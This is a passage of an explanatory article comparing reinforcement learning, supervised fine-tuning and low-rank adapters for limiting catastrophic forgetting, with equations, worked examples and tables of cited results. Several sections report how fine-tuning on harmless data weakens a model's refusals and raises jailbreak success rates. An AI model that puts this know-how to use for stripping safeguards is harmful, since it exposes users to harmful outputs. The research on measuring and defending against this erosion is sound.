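# Low-rank adaptation, replay, safety-data mixing and constrained updates compared with reinforcement learning for limiting fine-tuning damage

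## What fine-tuning can damage and how the damage is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of data so that it does some task better. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so training on one task can damage abilities that the task doesn't use. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting and were already describing it in neural networks in the late 1980s.

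In 2025 and 2026 several groups reported that reinforcement learning (RL) does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the more common method. Developers can also limit the damage by freezing the original weights and training a small correction beside them (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), mixing earlier data into the new training set (replay), adding examples of safe refusals, or stopping the weights from moving in certain directions. Whether RL works better than these methods depends a good deal on how one defines and measures damage.

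### Two ways to teach a model to call a tool

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to use the company's own software. When a customer asks where order 5512 is, the model should respond with a function call such as `find_order(id=5512)`. An off-the-shelf model sometimes does this, but at other times it invents a function name or asks for an order number the customer has already given. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) uses a similar tool-use test, scored by matching the model's calls and their arguments against an answer key.

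With SFT, the company collects prompts together with correct answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. For a prompt *x* and a given answer *y\**, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights and π<sub>θ</sub> for the probabilities the model assigns. Lowering this loss means raising the probability of each token of the given answer, once the model has seen the prompt and the tokens before it. The answers come from outside the model. Staff may write them, or a stronger model may: in Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), *Retaining by Doing*, a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote answers for models with 8 billion or fewer. The field calls such data off-policy, "policy" being the RL word for a model's way of answering.

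With RL, the company supplies a checker and lets the model write the answers. The model produces several attempts at the same prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the call is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the RL loss in a form that makes the comparison easy:

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

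𝔼 means an average, here over prompts from the data set *D* and answers *y* drawn from the model itself. *A* is the advantage, a score for how well an answer did against other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, the RL algorithm that both groups used, computes it from the rewards in each batch of attempts. If one attempt in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

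Both losses contain the log-probability of the answer *y*. They differ in where *y* comes from and in the weight *A*, which can be negative and so push the model away from an answer. RL data is on-policy because the current model has just produced it. Saved answers that the model wrote before training become off-policy as soon as the weights change.

Many RL recipes also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The version that Chen and colleagues write down maximises

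$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *r* is the reward, π<sub>0</sub> is the model before fine-tuning and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out of their RL runs.

### KL divergence, and why its direction matters

The KL in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

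$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence from *P* to *Q* compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each possible answer. It takes the logarithm of the answer's probability under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*, then averages these logarithms, weighted by *P*'s probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes the result.

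In the company example, suppose two functions would both find the order, and the original model calls each half the time. After fine-tuning, it calls one 99% of the time and the other 1%. Using natural logarithms, KL(original ‖ tuned) is about 1.61, while KL(tuned ‖ original) is about 0.64. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, KL(original ‖ tuned) grows without limit, but KL(tuned ‖ original) never passes 0.69. KL(original ‖ tuned) penalises the tuned model for abandoning things the original used to do, while KL(tuned ‖ original) penalises it for taking up things the original would hardly ever have done.

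The usual names for the two directions, forward and reverse, cause some confusion here, because different papers attach them to different pairs of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the tuned model with the original one, and call KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) forward. Chen and colleagues compare the model in training with a target π\*, the ideal policy for the task. In their usage SFT minimises a forward divergence, since

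$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*)$$

and the entropy term *H*(π\*) does not depend on the weights. RL with the drift penalty minimises the reverse, KL(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π\*), where the target is the original model reweighted towards rewarded answers: π\*(y|x) is proportional to π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Minimising the forward divergence is mode-covering, meaning the model has to give probability to everything the target does. Minimising the reverse divergence is mode-seeking, meaning the model can settle on one part of the target and neglect the rest. Both groups report that RL forgets less than SFT, although this reasoning suggests it would forget more.

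### Gain, forgetting and retention

Gain is the improvement on the new task. Forgetting is the drop on earlier ones, usually an average over several tests. Writing Acc for accuracy, π<sub>T</sub> for the model after training and *M* for the number of earlier tests:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\pi_T) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\pi_0), \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathrm{Acc}_j(\pi_0) - \mathrm{Acc}_j(\pi_T)\big]$$

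Retention is how much of a model's earlier performance survives fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues measure it in nine categories: coding, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to avoid refusal).

The last two measure safety behaviour and the other seven measure ability. An average over all nine can hide a large drop in safety. If a model lost 45 percentage points on each safety test and nothing on the others, the average would fall by only 10 points. Joshi and colleagues also report results by category, and those are the figures to use for judging safety.

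An average score can also hide forgetting within a single test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another, so they count individual questions. A question answered correctly before training and incorrectly after counts as forgotten, and the reverse counts as what they call backward transfer. If a model scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, the average shows no change, yet 120 answers may have gone from right to wrong and another 120 from wrong to right.

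Some of those flips are due to chance. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. At 70% accuracy on four-option questions, that implies about 100 lucky guesses before training. They multiply those 100 by the 30% error rate after training and subtract the resulting 30 from the 120 flips, which leaves about 90 forgotten questions. That correction may well be too small. If the model is still guessing on the same questions, it should get three in four of those 100 wrong the second time, which would account for 75 of the 120 flips.

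Even a corrected count does not prove that a model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read through the errors of models that developers had trained further on code and found weaker instruction-following. Asked who was president, such a model might answer but continue into code, burying the answer. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Consistent with this, most of the loss in Joshi and colleagues' runs came from tests where the model has to write out a response, while scores on fixed-option tests, such as those of general knowledge, stayed comparatively stable. Much of what benchmarks record as forgetting may be trouble producing a usable answer, which still matters to a company whose assistant has stopped following instructions.

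Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after common kinds of further training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Earlier laboratory studies, which often trained a model on one task after another, had reported much more.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and measuring the share it fulfils. This share is called the harmfulness rate or the attack success rate, and lower is better. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so careful researchers also check for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

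Training on harmful examples can strip out a model's refusals, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary data can weaken them too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories prohibited by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and had GPT-4 grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after. The open model Llama-2-7b-Chat also got worse on every harmless data set they tried. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may have forgotten some of its safety training, or training it to be more helpful may have conflicted with its caution.

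Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with two newer open models and two harmless data sets, training each combination five times with different random seeds. Harmfulness rose in every case, but the amount varied considerably. With the same model, data and settings, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. They also had one of the models write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. This did far less damage, which suggests that the main cause was the unfamiliar answers in the original data, more than the mechanics of training.

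Fine-tuning can also reduce safety much more than ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 harmless examples, which raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is a worst case across several models and settings, so the two figures are not a matched pair, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that alone.

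However, harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers. The rate of harmful responses rose from 9.4% to 17.1% in a small Llama model that learned to answer yes-or-no reading questions, but fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in a Qwen model that learned school mathematics. Whether the rate rose or fell could depend on the model and the set of harmful questions, and the automated judges were unreliable on garbled answers. The later work supports the view that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, sometimes drastically, and that nobody can assume a particular model is unaffected without testing it.

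### Comparing methods at equal gain

A method that learns nothing forgets nothing. The figures below are invented, and show three ways in which the company's training might turn out.

| | Tool calls correct | Gain (points) | Average on earlier ability tests | Forgetting (points) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | – | 70% | – | 95% |
| Run A | 42% | 2 | 70% | 0 | 95% |
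| Run B | 65% | 25 | 61% | 9 | 90% |
| Run C | 65% | 25 | 68% | 2 | 72% |

Run A forgot the least, but it is no use to the company. Setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, close to zero would match its record on forgetting. Runs B and C reached the same gain, so the difference between them reflects how they reached it. C kept more ability than B but lost far more refusals, and a company that looked only at the ability column would pick C without noticing that loss.

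Real experiments have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold in one form of SFT, the model forgot less but also learned less, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues found two SFT settings whose final scores differed by about one point on tool use but about nine points on earlier abilities. A study that represents SFT by a single run could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which run it used.

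One way around this is to train many models with each method. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings and plotted new-task performance against performance on earlier tasks. They then drew each method's Pareto frontier, the line through the runs that no other run of that method beats on both measures. Comparing two frontiers at the same new-task gain shows which method forgets less. Joshi and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, setting a limit on forgetting, such as two points, and checking which method gains most within it.

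Safety comparisons need the same discipline, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests of Safe LoRA show. This defence adjusts a model's weight changes after training to protect its refusals. Ordinary LoRA training had raised a Llama model's score on school mathematics from 46% to 68%, and 6.9% of the trained model's responses to harmful requests were judged unsafe. The safest version of Safe LoRA cut unsafe responses to 2.5%, but it also lowered the mathematics score to 50%, removing most of the gain. Another version cut unsafe responses to 3.2% and kept the score at 68%.

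## The case for reinforcement learning: training on the model's own answers

RL can reward only the answers a model produces. If the company's support assistant never calls a function named `find_parcel`, RL cannot reward that call and can only reweight the calls the assistant already makes. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model towards any answer in the data set, however unlikely the model was to give it.

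Advocates of RL see this limit as its main strength. Most tasks have several good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. The less that behaviour changes, the less of its earlier ability the model should lose.

### RL and SFT at the same gain

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, using maths problems, chemistry questions and tool calls. SFT needs full written answers, which the maths data lacked, so they had a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, attempt each problem up to 16 times and kept one attempt that reached the right result. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers in the same way. The RL runs used the same prompts with a reward of 1 or 0. After each run, the researchers retested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming,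 but not refusals.

RL's frontier was nearly flat on all three tasks, so the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT's frontier sloped down, most steeply in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. On chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old ability at modest gains, but that ability fell quickly as accuracy on the new task approached its highest values. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started with better general scores, but these still fell as SFT improved accuracy on the chemistry questions.

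Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They averaged the drop over the tasks they had not trained on, a maths test and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points; a negative drop is a slight improvement.

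| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
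| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The cleanest comparison is Qwen on general knowledge, where SFT and RL made gains within a point of each other, but the drop was 14.6 points with SFT and 0.2 with RL. On instruction-following, SFT learned more than RL in both models, so some of its larger drop may be due to the extra learning. These averages include the safety sets but don't show how much of a drop came from lost refusals.

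In one extreme case, SFT on the Countdown puzzle cut Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, from 41.6% to zero. After RL on the same puzzle, the model won 42.0% of comparisons. The score of zero seems more likely to mean that the model stopped writing conversational replies than that it lost its knowledge.

The gap also appears when developers train a model on one task after another. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, scores had fallen from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT but was 48.3% after GRPO. These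 were single runs, and SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as RL's. The model also learned some tasks much better with SFT. On questions about pathology images, its score rose from 21.8% before training to 62.2% at the end of SFT and 41.3% at the end of GRPO.

Robotics experiments show similar results. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simulated robot to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL again gave the better trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old skills. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models trained with RL on a series of tasks forgot little, and replacing RL with SFT brought back severe forgetting. But RL was only one of several components of that method, and removing any of the others also brought the forgetting back.

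All of these comparisons depend on how well the researchers tuned SFT, and later work with retuned baselines disputes the size of the gap.

### Own answers or wrong answers?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers, learns from wrong answers as well as right ones and, in many recipes, penalizes drift from the starting model. Any of these differences could be what protects old abilities.

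Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the answers from the use of wrong ones by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from the current model** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Answers from outside** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model, gives each correct one a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. That amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with fresh samples at every step. SimPO trains on pairs, each with a correct answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a wrong one *y<sub>l</sub>*, and here both came from outside the model. Its loss is

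$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)\big]$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with less forgetting. They also had a smaller KL divergence from the original model, which Shenfeld and colleagues propose as a general predictor of forgetting. This is good evidence that RL can retain old abilities without training on wrong answers. But it comes from one task and one small model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in the source of its answers.

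Lai and colleagues explain RL's advantage differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe their explanation as learning from negative examples, but the argument is more specific than that and concerns how the advantage scales each update. Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update as its size in the directions of weight space that matter to earlier tasks. For an advantage equal to the reward minus a baseline, they derive the approximation

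$$\text{risk}_{\text{RL}} \approx \mathrm{Var}[r] \cdot \text{risk}_{\text{SFT}}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of *p*, the reward variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one quarter. It is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and GRPO then makes no reward-driven update. SFT trains on every example, including those the model can already do and those far beyond its ability. In discussing rival explanations, Lai and colleagues emphasize this skipping of uninformative examples. That seems wise, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels most of the variance scaling but does not affect the skipping.

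Chen and colleagues tested whether the advantage matters by using REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that scales each update by the raw reward. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.6 points on general knowledge and lost nothing elsewhere, so GRPO's advantage isn't essential for preventing forgetting. Their Countdown result is weaker evidence because, although REINFORCE again caused no forgetting, it raised the score by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

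The two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests. Suppose a model always answers a prompt correctly and 1–0 Reinforce trains it on its own samples. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, and because the probabilities must add up to one, these updates cancel out on average. If the model always fails, every update is zero. Sampling from the current model therefore skips both kinds of prompt on average, which is the effect Lai and colleagues attribute to the advantage. SFT on another source's answer to an easy question lacks this cancellation and keeps pulling the model towards that source's wording.

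On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee retention either. Lai and colleagues also tried ReMax, an RL algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. When the trained model reasoned before answering, its MMLU-Pro score was 12.1 points below the original model's, not much less than the 16.9-point drop under SFT.

The drift penalty may not explain most of RL's advantage, but removing it can make training unstable and lower some scores. Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and got about the same gain and drop everywhere except in Llama models trained on instruction-following. In those models, REINFORCE also caused more forgetting than GRPO, with a drop of 7.7 points against 3.4 in the 8-billion-weight model. Lai and colleagues removed the penalty too, and the final average over their seven tasks barely changed, from 60.0%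 to 59.5%. But training became unstable on the later tasks, and they had to restart it several times. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture, the score with reasoning fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2% without the penalty, whereas GRPO with the penalty raised it to 88.5%.

### Why reweighting keeps a model close to where it started

Suppose that, for one prompt, a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and three correct answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in proportion, their probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each has doubled, so KL(new ‖ old) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model instead learns to imitate perfectly a teacher that always answers C, KL(new ‖ old) is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Both new models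 always answer this prompt correctly, but the imitator's KL divergence from the original model is more than four times as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that covers the general case. Let *p* be the model's distribution over a finite set of answers, and keep only samples with a reward of 1. The resulting distribution is the solution to

$$\arg\min_{q}\ \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] = 1$$

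That is, no other distribution that is always correct lies closer to *p*. The proof takes any always-correct *q* and splits its divergence in two. Writing *S* for the set of correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term depends only on how often the original model was right, so no method can avoid it. In the example it equals 0.69. The other term is zero when *q* keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and positive otherwise. For the teacher who always gives C, it is ln 10, or about 2.3, which brings the total to 3.0.

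The theorem extends this from a single round of filtering to a whole RL run. It treats policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, as two alternating steps. The first filters the answers of the current policy π<sub>t</sub>, keeping the correct ones in their existing proportions:

$$q_t(y) = \pi_t(y \mid S)$$

The second step fits the model to what remains. It selects the policy π with the smallest KL(*q<sub>t</sub>* ‖ π) from Π, the set of policies the model can represent, and the next round starts from there. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy in Π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>), even though the training objective doesn't include π<sub>0</sub>. Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions RL's razor.

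The conditions require Π to have the geometry of an exponential family, which neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Each fitting step must also be exact, or close enough that the errors add up to a finite total. Practical RL takes a small step and then samples again, which changes the outcome. In the example, the first small step raises A's score (the number the model converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to 0.3 and C's by an amount proportional to 0.05, so A pulls ahead of C and the gap keeps growing.

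Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model of this process. They find that without a drift penalty, the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a very weak penalty, it keeps the valid strategies in their original proportions. In the example, collapsing onto A produces a drift of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, which is more than the theorem's 0.69 but much less than 3.0. SFT would produce exactly the same drift if the teacher always gave A, so the danger of SFT depends heavily on who writes the answers.

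The theorem also does not cover prompts outside the training set, where forgetting happens. Cheng and colleagues address this gap by modelling an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their theory, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated. RL therefore preserves more of the model's original strategies, but it can still cause forgetting if another task needs a strategy that did not work in training.

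Their experiments show both effects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. SFT on answers written by a larger Qwen model did more damage overall, especially to Gemma, which got worse on every kind of task outside maths. Qwen3-14B-Base lost less and improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, presumably because the teacher's answers were closer to its own.

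Cheng and colleagues also checked whether RL only reweights strategies the model already has. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from Qwen before RL with 16 from after it. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if RL only reweights. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier ones. Sixteen samples are too few to tell a new strategy from a rare one, so this doesn't refute the reweighting view. The narrowing can also hurt performance. In maths especially, the trained models often solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts.

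### Old and new modes

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why RL preserves old behaviour better than SFT, even though reverse KL is mode-seeking and so would be expected to make RL lose more of it. Bell curves represent behaviours in the simulation. The target distribution has an old curve with 75% of the probability and a new curve with 25%. They measure how much of each target curve the model's distribution covers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

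If the model is a single bell curve over the old hump, reverse KL (standing for RL) forgets slightly more than forward KL (standing for SFT), as the usual intuition predicts. By the time coverage of the new hump has risen by 0.9, coverage of the old hump has fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. The result reverses if the model starts with two humps, one roughly on the old behaviour and a spare one some way from the new. At the same gain of 0.9, forward KL loses 0.12 of its coverage of the old hump because it moves probability away from it to cover the new data. Reverse KL moves the spare hump to the new behaviour and leaves the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-hump case because it has many behaviours. Even in that case, RL starts to forget when the new behaviour is far enough from anything the model already does.

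The simulation has a weakness that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) identifies. Its forward-KL objective fits data from the new hump alone, while its reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that includes the old one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out the consequences. If the humps don't overlap and the model gives the old one a share β of its probability, then

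$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_\beta) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_{\text{new}})$$

where *p*<sub>new</sub> is the new data and *q*<sub>new</sub> the model's version of it. At β = 0.75 the first term is about 1.39, and the only way to remove it is to take β to zero. SFT on new data alone will therefore erase the old hump if it runs for long enough, even if the model already represents both humps perfectly. The reverse-KL target contains the old hump, so the objective penalises the model for dropping it. If SFT gets a share of old data as well, its best solution keeps that share of the old hump.

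Much of the contrast therefore comes from the different targets of the two objectives, and only part of it from the direction of the KL divergence. In real RL, the drift penalty adds the old behaviour to the target, yet in Chen and colleagues' own experiments RL retained old abilities without that penalty, so the simulation can't fully explain the result. The simulation also puts old and new behaviour into a single distribution, whereas most of a language model's old abilities concern prompts that neither method trains on.

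### How fresh the answers have to be

RL takes a lot of compute because it samples new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues looked for a compromise that needs less, and first tried what they call Self-SFT. The original model writes five answers to each prompt, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest for two passes. This did not prevent forgetting. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B dropped 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 for SFT on a larger model's answers and 0.3 for GRPO.

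That result fits poorly with the theory. According to the lemma, the original model's correct answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should do almost no harm. It probably does harm because the model trains repeatedly on at most five samples per prompt and fits those particular samples instead of the full distribution. Fresh sampling corrects for this, because an answer stops being informative once it has become too common. Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers did far less harm to its refusals, which suggests that the outcome also depends on the training settings and on what one measures.

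Training on the model's own answers can limit forgetting even when they are resampled less often than in RL. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and is then trained on the correct ones with ordinary SFT. Chen and colleagues ran this on two Qwen models, for instruction-following and general knowledge, until accuracy on the new task matched that of SFT on the larger model's answers. The models forgot little or nothing. A company could get much of RL's benefit with a standard SFT pipeline by pausing once per pass to generate and check answers.

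SFT can also limit forgetting when it uses answers produced through RL. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers that GRPO had generated during its own training, the model gained slightly less than with GRPO and forgot slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a model that had already been through RL, and matched RL's trade-off between gain and forgetting. Those answers are off-policy for the model that learns from them. Keeping the model close to its existing behaviour therefore seems to matter more than training it on answers it has just written.

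Studies of distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token, support this reading. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that training the student on its own answers gave no consistent advantage in retention, and that the learning rate mattered more. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) offers a reason, based on a method in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. The teacher corrects the student's own answers, but those corrections can move the student further from the original model than success on the task requires. A reward for correctness lets the model keep its existing approach to a problem if the answers are correct, while a teacher's token-by-token corrections can change that approach even when it works.

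## The case for low-rank adapters: learning less and forgetting less

If a model keeps its old abilities by staying close to its original behaviour, a developer may not need RL and could instead keep SFT but restrict how the weights can change. LoRA is the most widely used restriction of this kind. Developers adopted it to save memory, and retention of old abilities looked like an added benefit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the evidence for this benefit, and its title became the slogan for it.

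### A small correction to frozen weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

*W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is much smaller than either. For an input *x*, the correction adds γ*A*(*Bx*) to the output. Multiplying by *B* reduces *x* to *r* numbers, and multiplying by *A* expands them into *d* numbers. At rank 1, the correction responds to only one pattern in the input and can only add a multiple of one fixed pattern to the output.

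A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 values, about 0.8% as many as full fine-tuning would.

Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The first step changes only *B*, because the gradient for *A* contains *B* as a factor. After training, the developer can add γ*AB* to *W* permanently or keep the adapter separate.

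The developer also chooses the scaling constant α and the matrices to adapt. Dividing by *r*, which was meant to keep the size of the correction steady as the rank changes, shrinks high-rank corrections too much when α is fixed. Biderman and colleagues got the best results with α = 2*r*, which makes γ equal to 2 at every rank. The first LoRA experiments adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which relates tokens to one another. The usual advice now is to adapt all the attention and feedforward matrices, and in Biderman and colleagues' tests most of the benefit came from the feedforward ones.

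### Code and maths at ranks 16 to 256

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, each in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and instruction tuning used about 100,000 or more question-answer pairs for up to 16 passes. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after tuning the learning rate for each method. They measured gains in coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and gains in maths with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured retention as the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

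| New task | Method | New-task score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, pretraining (20 billion tokens) | Full | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code, instruction tuning | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Maths, pretraining (20 billion tokens) | Full | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Maths, instruction tuning | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
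| | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |

In code pretraining, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But the 7-point difference in retention compares the two methods at different levels of coding gain. After only 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on HumanEval, close to LoRA's final score, and 59.9% on retention. Compared with full fine-tuning at that point, LoRA's final retention score was only about 2 points higher, and LoRA had trained on five times as much data.

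Instruction tuning on code is the best case for LoRA. The rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning's highest HumanEval score and kept 18.5 points more of the earlier performance. Part of that gap comes from the extra passes over the training data that full fine-tuning needed, but after four passes of each, LoRA was ahead on both measures. The HumanEval match is a little fragile, since full fine-tuning did better when the researchers sampled more varied answers. Lower ranks did not match full fine-tuning's highest score, with rank 16 scoring 35.8% and rank 64 scoring 41.7% after four passes.

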